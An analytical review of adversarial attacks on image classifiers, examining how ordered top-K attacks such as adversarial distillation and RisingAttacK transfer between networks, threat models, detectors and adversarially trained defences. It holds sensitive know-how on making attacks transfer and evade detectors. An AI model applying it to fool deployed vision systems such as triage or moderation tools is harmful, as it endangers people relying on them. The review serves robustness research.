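Suppose an attacker computes a changed image x + δ on network A, the surrogate, without using the weights or gradients of network B, and then submits the image to B. An untargeted attack transfers if B's highest-scoring label is wrong, and a targeted attack transfers if that label is the chosen one. An ordered top-K attack transfers only if B's K highest-scoring labels are the chosen labels in the chosen order. The transfer rate is the share of images for which the attack transfers.

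Studies can count the share of attacks that transfer in different ways. If an attack succeeds on network A for 80 of 100 images and on network B for 20 of those 80, the rate is 20% of all attempts or 25% of the successful ones. Network B may also misclassify some images without any attack, which inflates the rate for untargeted attacks. This barely affects ordered top-five attacks, because five random targets almost never fill the top five places by accident.

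"Transfer" could also describe two other processes. One is adversarial distillation itself, which fits a single network's output to a distribution the attacker has written. The other is ordinary distillation, in which an attacker trains network A on network B's outputs, moving knowledge from B to A before any attack begins. An attacker could train A on B's outputs, run adversarial distillation on A and then submit the resulting image to B, but only the last step tests whether the attack transfers.

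### What is known about ordered attacks

Zhang and Wu designed adversarial distillation for the clear-box setting and report no transfer tests in their 2020 paper. Paniagua and colleagues say QuadAttacK transfers poorly because it is fitted to one network's features, but they give no transfer rate in the main text or the appendices.

Their explanation may be incomplete. Adversarial distillation also follows the gradients of a single network, and other researchers have worked in feature space to make targeted attacks transfer. Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang who devised adversarial distillation) report that one such attack, computed on a ResNet, made VGG16 return the chosen label for 43.5% of images. QuadAttacK looks for the nearest features that barely satisfy the order, and that narrow margin may hurt transfer more than the use of feature space does.

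In the RisingAttacK paper, Paniagua and colleagues argue that more powerful clear-box attacks provide a foundation for stronger opaque-box ones, but they don't test this. RisingAttacK's main improvement is smaller perturbations, which could make the attack transfer less well to other networks.

The missing test would need little compute, because the RisingAttacK experiments already used the same images and random target lists for all four networks. Running each finished image through the other three networks would take three forward passes per image and give transfer rates for twelve pairs of networks.

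### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues measured how well both untargeted and targeted attacks transfer. They computed attacks on ResNet-50 for 1,000 images from a 2017 competition and tested them on five other networks. They used I-FGSM, which repeats the single step of FGSM with a smaller step size. It changed each colour value by at most 16/255, in steps of 4/255. They ran 20 steps for untargeted attacks and 200 for targeted ones.

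A second version of the attack added three common techniques for improving transfer: momentum, random transformations of the image before each gradient calculation, and gradient smoothing. The next table shows the percentage success rates with cross-entropy loss.

| Network | Untargeted, plain | Targeted, plain | Untargeted, with aids | Targeted, with aids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 100 | 92.4 | 100 | 100 |
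| ResNet-152 | 85.2 | 1.0 | 99.4 | 41.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.4 | 0.5 | 99.3 | 38.2 |
| VGG16 | 76.4 | 0.3 | 98.4 | 26.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 10.6 |
| Inception v3 | 34.8 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 3.4 |

The plain targeted attack almost never transferred, even with ten times as many steps as the untargeted one. The aids helped a lot, but targeted transfer still depended heavily on the pair of networks. Targeted transfer worked best on ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family as the surrogate.

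An untargeted attack succeeds on the second network if that network returns any of the 999 wrong labels. If an image loses the features that both networks use to recognise a terrier, the second will probably return a wrong label, though perhaps not the same one as the first. A targeted attack also needs the change to favour the same new label on both networks. On Inception v3, the plain targeted attack left the chosen label at an average rank of 607 out of 1,000. A random label would rank around 500th on average, so the attack apparently didn't move the image towards its target on that network.

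The number of labels seems to matter too. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, and on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10. With momentum and cross-entropy, targeted attacks computed on a ResNet-50 transferred to a smaller ResNet for 93.4% of CIFAR-10 images but only 11.4% of CIFAR-100 images. Untargeted transfer fell only from 99.5% to 95.1%. The two collections differ in other ways, such as how finely they divide similar objects, so the number of labels may not explain the whole drop.

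Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call untargeted attacks more challenging, based on how close each attack brings a label to its ideal rank. With their best loss on DenseNet-121, the chosen label reached an average rank of 4.5, where the ideal is 1, while the true label fell only to 483, where the ideal is 1,000. This comparison doesn't measure how hard it is to make each attack succeed, because an untargeted attack already succeeds when the true label ranks second.

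### What helps an attack transfer

Zhang and colleagues found that, with the step size held fixed, taking more steps improved transfer until it levelled off, and I-FGSM eventually transferred better than FGSM. Researchers had widely believed that stronger clear-box attacks transfer worse, because I-FGSM fools the surrogate more often than FGSM but had transferred less well. They inferred that repeated steps overfit the perturbation to the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual settings compute the step size by dividing the cap on the perturbation by the number of steps, so an attack with more steps also takes smaller ones.

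Transfer also rose with the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. The norm can't be the only cause, since FGSM changes nearly every value by the maximum allowed and I-FGSM still transferred better. But the correlation suggests that ordered attacks may transfer poorly, because they search for the smallest perturbation that works. If every value in a 224 × 224 image changes by 16/255, the ℓ2 norm is 24.3. Adversarial distillation with five targets averaged 1.35 on ResNet-50 at its largest budget, about one eighteenth of that.

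The choice of loss also makes a large difference to targeted transfer. Cross-entropy for a label y is ln Σ exp(z(j)) − z(y), and Zhang and colleagues subtract the average of this quantity over all labels. The first term is the same for every label, so it cancels and leaves

L = mean(z) − z(y).

An untargeted attack raises this loss for the true label, and a targeted attack lowers it for the chosen one. In the targeted case, the gradient raises the target's logit and lowers all the others equally. Cross-entropy lowers them in proportion to their current probabilities. If the target has a probability of 0.999 and one rival has 0.0009, that rival receives 90% of the downward push. The strongest rival on the surrogate may be unimportant on another network, so an equal push should transfer better. (I-FGSM uses only the sign of each value in the image gradient, so the size of the push doesn't matter,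 only how it is divided.)

With all three aids, the new loss raised targeted transfer from 38.2% to 70.2% on DenseNet-121, from 26.5% to 59.8% on VGG16 and from 3.4% to 9.3% on Inception v3. Attacking ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together raised it further, to 81.7% on VGG16 and 30.7% on Inception v3.

The year before, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021) had used an even simpler logit loss that maximised only the target's logit. Zhang and colleagues report comparable targeted transfer with their own loss. They found that a network's logits nearly always sum to about zero, for both clean and attacked images. The mean logit is then also about zero, so minimising mean(z) − z(t) is almost the same as maximising z(t), which explains the similar results.

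Adversarial distillation uses a target distribution, P, that sets a finite lead for the target classes over the others. In its usual form, the KL loss pushes a target's logit back down once the target's probability exceeds its value in P, whereas the logit loss keeps raising the target's logit as long as the perturbation cap allows. I would therefore expect the logit loss to transfer better for a single target, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

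Another approach trains a separate network, a generator, to produce perturbations for any image. Chen, Sun and colleagues write in *Dual-Flow* that such generators generally transfer very well. The transfer rate is relatively low, however, for multi-target generators, which let the attacker pick any one of many labels for each image. They attribute this to the generator's limited capacity. An ordered attack has to place several labels in the same image, which these generators were not built to do.

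### How far the true label falls

Part of an ordered attack's effect may well transfer to other networks. Every successful ordered attack pushes the true label out of the top K, and Zhang and colleagues measured how far untargeted attacks push it down the ranking on other networks. The table gives their results with all three aids.

| Loss | Average rank on ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Average rank on DenseNet-121 | Wrong first label on DenseNet-121 (%) |
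| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin loss | 427 | 78 | 98.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 807 | 221 | 99.3 |
| Their own loss | 1,000 | 483 | 99.2 |

The success rates are nearly identical, but the ranks differ by a factor of six. A loss that pushes the true label further down the ranking on the surrogate also does so on the second network. The order of the losses is the same on all five networks, with and without the aids. This supports the study's main claim that top-K strength transfers, but "top-K" here refers to the rank of a single label.

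They also varied the softmax temperature, which divides the logits in ordinary distillation. With cross-entropy, the true label's average rank on the surrogate was 347 at a temperature of 1/8, 753 at 1 and almost 1,000 at 8. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so the attack raises the wrong labels' logits more evenly. Raising the temperature would be less desirable in adversarial distillation, because the loss would then weight errors in all 1,000 logits roughly equally, including those of labels whose order doesn't matter.

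### Why an ordered list should be harder still

Networks often rank labels differently, even for an unaltered image. For two photographs, Paniagua and colleagues list the top 30 labels from each of the four networks they attacked. One shows a redshank, a wading bird, and all four networks rank "redshank" first. ResNet-50 and DEiT-B also have the same labels in second through fifth place. ViT-B swaps the second and third labels, and DenseNet-121 ranks "breakwater" fifth, where ResNet-50 has "oystercatcher". Only six labels appear in all four top-30 lists.

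The other photograph shows a dogsled. All four networks again rank the right label first, but no two have the same top five labels, even ignoring order. Two photographs are only an illustration, but if networks trained on the same collection differ this much on ordinary images, an attack that barely produces a list of unrelated targets on one network is unlikely to produce it on another.

Ordered transfer can't be more common than transfer of the first target from the same images, because every ordered success also ranks that target first. Suppose that B ranks the first target first for 38.2% of images, the rate for cross-entropy on DenseNet-121, and that the other four targets always take the next four places in random order. Only one of the 24 possible orders is right, so the ordered rate would be 1.6%. The real order wouldn't be random, which could raise the rate, but the other four targets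 would often miss the top five, which would lower it.

### Training a surrogate on the target's outputs

An attacker who can't compute B's gradients may still be able to train a surrogate on its outputs. This is the only setting with a real teacher, which is B. Each query may return only the top label out of 1,000, but if B returns all the probabilities, the attacker gets 999 independent numbers and the complete ranking.

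The difference should matter more for ordered attacks than for ordinary ones. A surrogate trained only on first labels has to infer from other images which label B ranks second or fifth for a given image. Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing digit 3 shows how much soft labels can teach a student about classes it has never seen, but it tested classification, not attacks. Neither Zhang and Wu nor Paniagua and colleagues tested an ordered attack on a surrogate trained on soft labels, so the benefit for ordered transfer remains unmeasured.

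A surrogate can match network B's outputs without matching its gradients. Suppose two numbers describe an image: a, which varies between photographs, and b, which measures a fine pixel pattern and is zero in all of them. The target label's lead over the true label changes by 3a on B and by 3a + 4b on the surrogate. The two networks give identical outputs for every photograph, so training on photographs can't reveal the difference.

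The attack follows the surrogate's gradient, (3, 4), so a step of length 1 raises a by 0.6 and b by 0.8. The target class's lead grows by 5 on the surrogate but only by 1.8 on B. To correct the surrogate, the attacker would have to query B with images that contain the pattern, such as earlier adversarial examples. This takes more queries, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which patterns matter.

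### Using queries instead of transfer

With enough queries, the attacker can attack B directly and check each attempt. *GSBA^K*, by Reza and colleagues, does this for unordered top-K attacks, so its results don't show whether queries alone can produce a chosen order. Paniagua and colleagues describe the attack as geometric, meaning it uses the shape of the boundary between successful and unsuccessful images. *GSBA^K* builds on a 2023 attack that accounts for that boundary's curvature.

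Such attacks need a way to choose each step with few queries. Measuring the effect of every colour value separately would take 150,528 queries for a single gradient of a 224 × 224 image. An ordered version would also need its targets' scores. If a service returns only the top five labels, the attacker can't tell whether a change has moved a target from 500th place to 400th. Zhang and colleagues note that transfer can also make query attacks more effective, so a surrogate could supply a better starting image.

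### Would a wider gap transfer better?

Adversarial distillation might transfer better than QuadAttacK because it aims for a wider gap between the targets and the other labels, but this hasn't been tested. With five targets and no word similarity, the target distribution puts the last target 8.8 logits above every non-target label, while QuadAttacK requires a lead of only 0.2. A second network will score the labels somewhat differently, and a larger lead leaves more room for such differences.

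A test that changed the image rather than the network gives some indirect support for this. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to images they had attacked under the same perturbation cap, then checked the true label's rank on the surrogate. The noise brought the label from rank 390 back up to 33 with the margin loss, and from 1,000 to 201 with their own loss, so the attack that had pushed the label further down kept more of its effect.

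The wide gap would help with only part of the ordered goal. Adversarial distillation requires a lead of just 0.3 logits between neighbouring targets, compared with QuadAttacK's 0.2. Suppose that moving to a second network adds a normally distributed random error to each lead, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. A lead of 0.3 would then keep its sign 62% of the time, compared with 58% for a lead of 0.2 and 98% for a lead of 2. If the hypothesis is right, adversarial distillation should get the chosen labels into B's top five more often than QuadAttacK does, but it should do little better at putting them in order.

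The published search may also discard images with large leads, because it keeps the smallest successful perturbation even when its leads are small. A fair test would need to save the image with the largest leads instead, under a fixed limit on the perturbation.

The two attacks can be set to require the same logit gaps between targets. In adversarial distillation, with the first target still at 10 and word similarity switched off, spacing the targets 2 logits apart puts the five targets at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and all other labels at about 0. In QuadAttacK, raising the margin from 0.2 to 2 requires each target to exceed the next by at least 2, and the fifth to exceed all other labels by at least 2. Paniagua and colleagues point out that their method allows larger margins. In adversarial distillation, the fifth target would have a probability of about 0.0003 in the target distribution, so the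 attack might need many iterations to reach the required gap.

The experiment would run both attacks with these settings and with their original ones, using the same images, target lists, surrogate and ℓ2 norm. It would then test the resulting images on several other networks and record how often the first target ranks first, how often all five targets are in the top five, and how often all five are in the right order. It would also need to measure the leads on the surrogate, because an attack may not reach the leads specified in its settings.

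If wide leads help transfer, both attacks should transfer better with the new settings, and most of the difference between them should disappear once their leads are equal. If QuadAttacK still transfers less well at equal leads and equal norms, that would support Paniagua and colleagues' view that fitting the attack to one network's features keeps it from transferring well.

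## In what sense this is a strong threat model

In every published experiment with ordered attacks, whether by Zhang and Wu or by Paniagua and colleagues, the attacker has the weights of the network under attack. That is a strong assumption, but a threat model (a description of the attacker to guard against) also covers what the attacker must achieve and how much they may change the input.

| | What the ordered attacks assume | Effect on the attacker's task |
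| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The network's architecture, weights and gradients | Easier |
| Goal | K chosen labels in a chosen order | Harder |
| Allowed change | No cap, though the search tries to keep the change small | Easier |

Generous assumptions about the attacker, such as full access to the network, make a successful defence more impressive and a successful attack less so. Giving the attacker a harder goal makes a successful attack more impressive, but it also makes a failed attack weaker evidence that the network is safe.

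### Full access to the network

Testing a network against attackers with full access covers the worst case. Someone who has the weights can run the network on their own computer on as many images as they like, so they can use any attack that works through queries as well as attacks that need gradients. A network that withstands every attacker with full access therefore also withstands those with less.

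Full access is also realistic for some systems. Zhang and Wu took ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 from PyTorch's public model collection and AOGNet-12M from its GitHub page. Paniagua and colleagues used two other public collections, mmpretrain in their 2023 paper and timm in their 2025 paper. Anyone can download these weights, so a company that uses such a network unchanged gives attackers full access to it.

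Many companies keep their weights on their own servers, or retrain a public network on their own images and labels. Retraining for new labels replaces the last layer, which QuadAttacK needs to solve for its target features. Paniagua and colleagues conceded in 2023 that clear-box attacks are "less directly applicable in practice" than opaque-box ones, and said this makes the concern less serious. This limitation matters especially for ordered attacks, because nobody seems to have shown that they work without full access.

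### How much the attacker may change

None of the ordered attacks has a fixed cap on the perturbation, and many of the ten-target results would fail under the common cap of 8/255.

With short lists, by contrast, the changes can be too small for an ordinary image file to store. In Zhang and Wu's results, adversarial distillation's perturbations have an average ℓ1 norm of 109.6 with one target at 9×1000 on ResNet-50. Spread over 150,528 colour values, this averages 0.19 of the smallest step the file can store. With that average, at most 37% of the values can change by half a step or more. If the clean values are whole steps, saving the image rounds the rest back to their original values.

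With ten targets, the average change is 1.65 steps, so much more of the perturbation would survive rounding. But the targets' scores may be so close that rounding could change their order. An attacker could allow for rounding during the search, but neither Zhang and Wu nor Paniagua and colleagues report success rates after rounding. Their results therefore assume an attacker who can pass exact decimal values to the network, not just upload a photograph.

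### Every ordered success is also a top-1 success

For an image x and target list t₁, …, tₖ, let Sₖ be the set of changes δ that produce a valid image with the targets in the required order. Let S₁ be the set of changes that produce a valid image with t₁ in first place.

If δ is in Sₖ, the chain of inequalities for an ordered attack holds, so t₁ has a higher logit than every other label and δ is also in S₁. The whole of Sₖ therefore lies inside S₁, and

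smallest ‖δ‖ in Sₖ ≥ smallest ‖δ‖ in S₁,

because searching part of a set can't turn up anything smaller than searching all of it. (If the smallest change only produces a tie, the same holds for the limit that successful changes approach.) The proof works for any network and any norm. Since t₁ is never the true label, every change in S₁ is also a successful untargeted attack.

The earlier three-label network, with logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "bird", shows how much the sizes can differ. Suppose the attacker can change each logit separately and that we measure the change by its Euclidean length.

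| Goal | cat | dog | bird | Length of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean image) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog first | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| dog first, bird second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| bird first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| bird first, dog second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Each attack in the table ends in a tie, which a tiny further change breaks in the attacker's favour. Requiring "bird" in second place doubles the change needed to put "dog" first. Requiring "dog" in second place when "bird" is first takes no extra change, because putting "bird" first already means bringing all three labels level.

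The inequality applies only to attacks with the same first target. For a photograph of a terrier, an attack that targets an ordered list starting with another breed of terrier may need a smaller change to the image than a top-1 attack aimed at "volleyball".

The threat model also concerns the smallest changes that exist, whether or not a program finds them. In Paniagua and colleagues' experiments on ViT-B, RisingAttacK failed in 43% of attempts with five targets, but its results with ten targets suggest that a solution existed in nearly all of those attempts. Published success rates therefore depend on the search method as well as the network.

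### What a defender can conclude

For some networks, a defender can prove that no change below a certain norm can alter the first label of a given image. If the network classified the clean image correctly, this also rules out every ordered attack on it within that norm, so the defender doesn't need a separate proof for each of the roughly 10¹⁵ ordered lists of five labels.

A weaker guarantee, that the true label stays in the top five, is enough to rule out ordered top-five attacks, because a successful attack always pushes the true label to sixth place or lower.

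But a network that resists ordered attacks may still be easy to fool. In the three-label example, an attacker limited to a change of length 1 can't produce either of the ordered two-label lists but can easily put "dog" first. Similarly, in Zhang and Wu's experiments on ResNet-50, adversarial distillation with a budget of 9×30 almost never succeeded with ten targets but succeeded 99.9% of the time with one.

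An untargeted attack is the stricter test of whether a network can be fooled at all. Zhang and Wu's term "robustness" can obscure this, because it refers to how far an attack can push down the true label. An attack can be more robust in this sense without being a harder test for the network.

Ordered attacks are a better test of how much of the output an attacker can control than top-1 attacks. This control can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A targeted top-1 attack chooses one of 999 wrong labels, which takes about 10 bits. An ordered list of five labels takes about 50 bits, a list of ten about 100, and a list of thirty about 298. With 60 steps, RisingAttacK produced the chosen thirty-label list in 95.3% of attempts on ViT-B.

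Those attempts used only five random lists, so they don't show that attacks can produce every list. Still, Paniagua and colleagues have good reason to say that ordered attacks reveal something about a network's ranking that top-1 attacks don't.

### Systems that use the whole ranking

This control matters in practice if a later system, or a person, uses more than the first label. In 2025, Paniagua and colleagues name face unlock, medical triage, content moderation and recommendation systems as examples. These systems need different things from an attacker:

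- A face-unlock system usually has to decide only whether the face belongs to the owner. A top-1 attack is enough to change that decision.
- A content filter might block a picture if a banned label appears anywhere in its top five. The attacker then has to push that label to sixth place or lower, but the order of the other labels doesn't matter.
- A visual search service might turn a customer's photograph into a ranked list of labels and show products in the same order. Here an ordered attack would decide which kinds of product appear first, second and third.

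The search service best fits the ordered goal, but the attacker still has to alter the photograph that the service ranks. If a search engine instead scores each picture in its catalogue separately, changing one picture moves only that picture up or down.

Paniagua and colleagues (2023) describe two more detailed scenarios. In one, an attacker delays a patient's treatment by changing a mammogram tool's output from "Very High" to the list "Moderate, Low, Minimal".

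Comparing the ordered attack with a top-1 attack makes this scenario more convincing than comparing it with an unordered attack, as Paniagua and colleagues do. An attack that makes the smallest change that puts "Moderate" first may well leave "Very High" second. With its longer search, the Carlini-Wagner attack usually left the true label in ResNet-50's top five. A doctor who saw "Moderate, Very High" would have reason to look again, and the ordered attack removes that warning.

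The other scenario is a traffic-light controller that recognises emergency vehicles, public transit, commercial vehicles, personal cars and bicycles. It gives public transit slightly longer green lights during rush hour. To delay personal cars without attracting attention, an attacker makes the network rank them as commercial vehicles first and public transit second. According to Paniagua and colleagues, lanes used mainly by commercial vehicles would then get the longer green lights.

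This works only if the controller gives weight to the second label. If it acts on the first label alone, a top-1 attack aimed at "commercial vehicle" has the same effect. Paniagua and colleagues worry that a simpler attack might produce "emergency vehicle" and alert the operators, but a top-1 attacker also chooses the first label and would avoid that label.

Both scenarios involve far fewer labels than ImageNet. With seven risk levels, there are only 6 · 5 · 4 = 120 ordered lists of three wrong levels, so an attacker could try all of them. Risk levels also have a natural order, which the network's scores may follow, so a list such as Moderate, Low, Minimal could be easier to produce than a random one. All the published experiments use ImageNet, so they don't test this.

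### Detection

Paniagua and colleagues (2023) reasonably argue that many attacks produce a nonsensical set of predictions, which detectors may exploit, and that an ordered attack could be harder to notice because it could produce a plausible list. Suppose that after a top-1 attack, a network's top five labels for a photograph of a Norfolk terrier are, in order, volleyball, Norfolk terrier and three other breeds of terrier. A program that checks whether the top five labels belong together could flag "volleyball". An ordered attack could avoid this by making all five labels kinds of ball.

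The experiments mostly use random lists of target labels, such as table lamp, langur, wig, hip and piggy bank. A program that checks whether the top labels plausibly belong together would easily flag such a list, perhaps more easily than the result of a top-1 attack. There is some evidence that plausible lists require smaller changes to the image, because Zhang and Wu needed smaller changes when they targeted the wrong labels that the network already scored highest. But none of the papers on adversarial distillation, QuadAttacK and RisingAttacK measures how often a detector catches the attacked images.

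The 2025 version of the argument is weaker. Paniagua and colleagues write that an attacker who controls all the top predictions evades simple "Top-1 changed" detectors. But a successful ordered attack always changes the first label, because the network classified the clean image correctly and the target list never includes the true label. A detector that could tell when the first label had changed would catch every such attack.

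A detector could also look for unusually even probabilities among the top five labels, since networks often assign a much higher probability to the right label of an ordinary photograph. If each of five targets leads the next by exactly 0.2 logits, and the fifth leads the true label by 0.2, the first target's probability is at most 26%. Adversarial distillation's standard recipe gives the first of five targets about 33%. In Zhang and Wu's illustrated examples, adversarial distillation spreads the probability less evenly than the extended Carlini-Wagner attack, which may make it harder to detect this way.

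The attacker could choose larger gaps between the targets' logits. With a step of 2 instead of 0.3, and without word similarity, adversarial distillation's target distribution gives the first of five targets a probability of 83%. Reaching that distribution would probably take a larger perturbation. Other detectors examine the network's internal features instead of its output, and a plausible list of labels might not fool them.

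A useful test would run several detectors on top-1 attacks, ordered attacks with random lists and ordered attacks with plausible lists, all at the same norm. It would also count false alarms on clean images.

### The NIST guideline

Paniagua and colleagues also claim official support for ordered attacks. They write that security evaluations now recommend K > 1, and cite SP 800-226 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They say it discusses "Practical differentially-private Top-K selection" and uses a 2019 paper on this as its main example. They conclude that regulators need tests of whether an attack can change the order of the top K results.

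*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) is about protecting personal data. Its stated main goal is to help practitioners understand differentially private software. A typical question, according to NIST's announcement, is how to evaluate a vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a published result. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be a program that adds random noise before it publishes anything. In its basic form, the guarantee is

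P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible results. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular person's record was included.

Top-K selection is one use of this idea. Suppose a hospital wants to publish its five most common diagnoses in order. It adds noise to each count and publishes the five diagnoses with the highest noisy counts. If 120 patients have one diagnosis and 118 have another, the noise may reverse their order. The hospital may want to know how often this happens, because it makes the list less accurate.

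The likeness to an ordered attack is superficial. The hospital adds random noise to protect its patients, and any change in the order is a side effect, whereas an attacker calculates a change to one image to produce a particular ranking. Even if SP 800-226 discusses top-K selection just as Paniagua and colleagues describe, that would be advice about publishing data privately, not a recommendation to test image classifiers with ordered attacks.

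### Networks trained to resist attacks

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Zhang and Wu attacked only networks trained on clean images, and Paniagua and colleagues used standard public versions of their networks in 2023 and 2025. The high success rates of ordered attacks were therefore measured on undefended networks, which much simpler attacks also fool almost every time.

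Other benchmarks do measure defended networks. *RobustBench* compares them using AutoAttack, a set of clear-box and opaque-box attacks, and reports the share of images each network still classifies correctly. In its best-known test, the attacker may change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255.

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2026 summary of results on this test, lists only three results: 71.1% for a network by Peng and colleagues, 70.7% for one by Wang and colleagues, and 66.1% for one by Gowal and colleagues. The networks date from 2021 and 2023, so with so few results listed, the current record may be higher.

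The network by Peng and colleagues classifies 93.3% of clean images correctly. AutoAttack makes it misclassify a further 22.2% of all images, which is about 24% of those it had classified correctly. Ordered attacks start only from correctly classified images, so by the containment proof, an ordered attack with the same cap could succeed on at most about 24% of them, unless it found changes that AutoAttack had missed.

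That exception is possible because a high score on this benchmark doesn't prove that a network is safe. RobustBench accepts networks with proven guarantees but refers readers to other work for methods that aim to provide them. Its scores reflect the failures of a strong set of attacks, so a better attack could lower them. But any ordered attack that lowered them would also be a new untargeted attack.

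CIFAR-10 is also a limited test of ordered attacks because each image has only nine wrong labels. *RobustBench* provides more than 80 robust networks, so running RisingAttacK on defended networks should be straightforward. The experiment could also test long lists of labels if it used networks trained on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

Such an experiment would need a fixed cap on the perturbation. In the linear approximation that RisingAttacK uses, the change needed to close a given gap between two labels is inversely proportional to the length of the difference between their pixel gradients. If adversarial training made all these differences five times shorter, the attack would need a change about five times as large to close the same gap. Without a cap, the attack might still succeed on nearly every image, and the defence's only visible effect would be larger perturbation norms.
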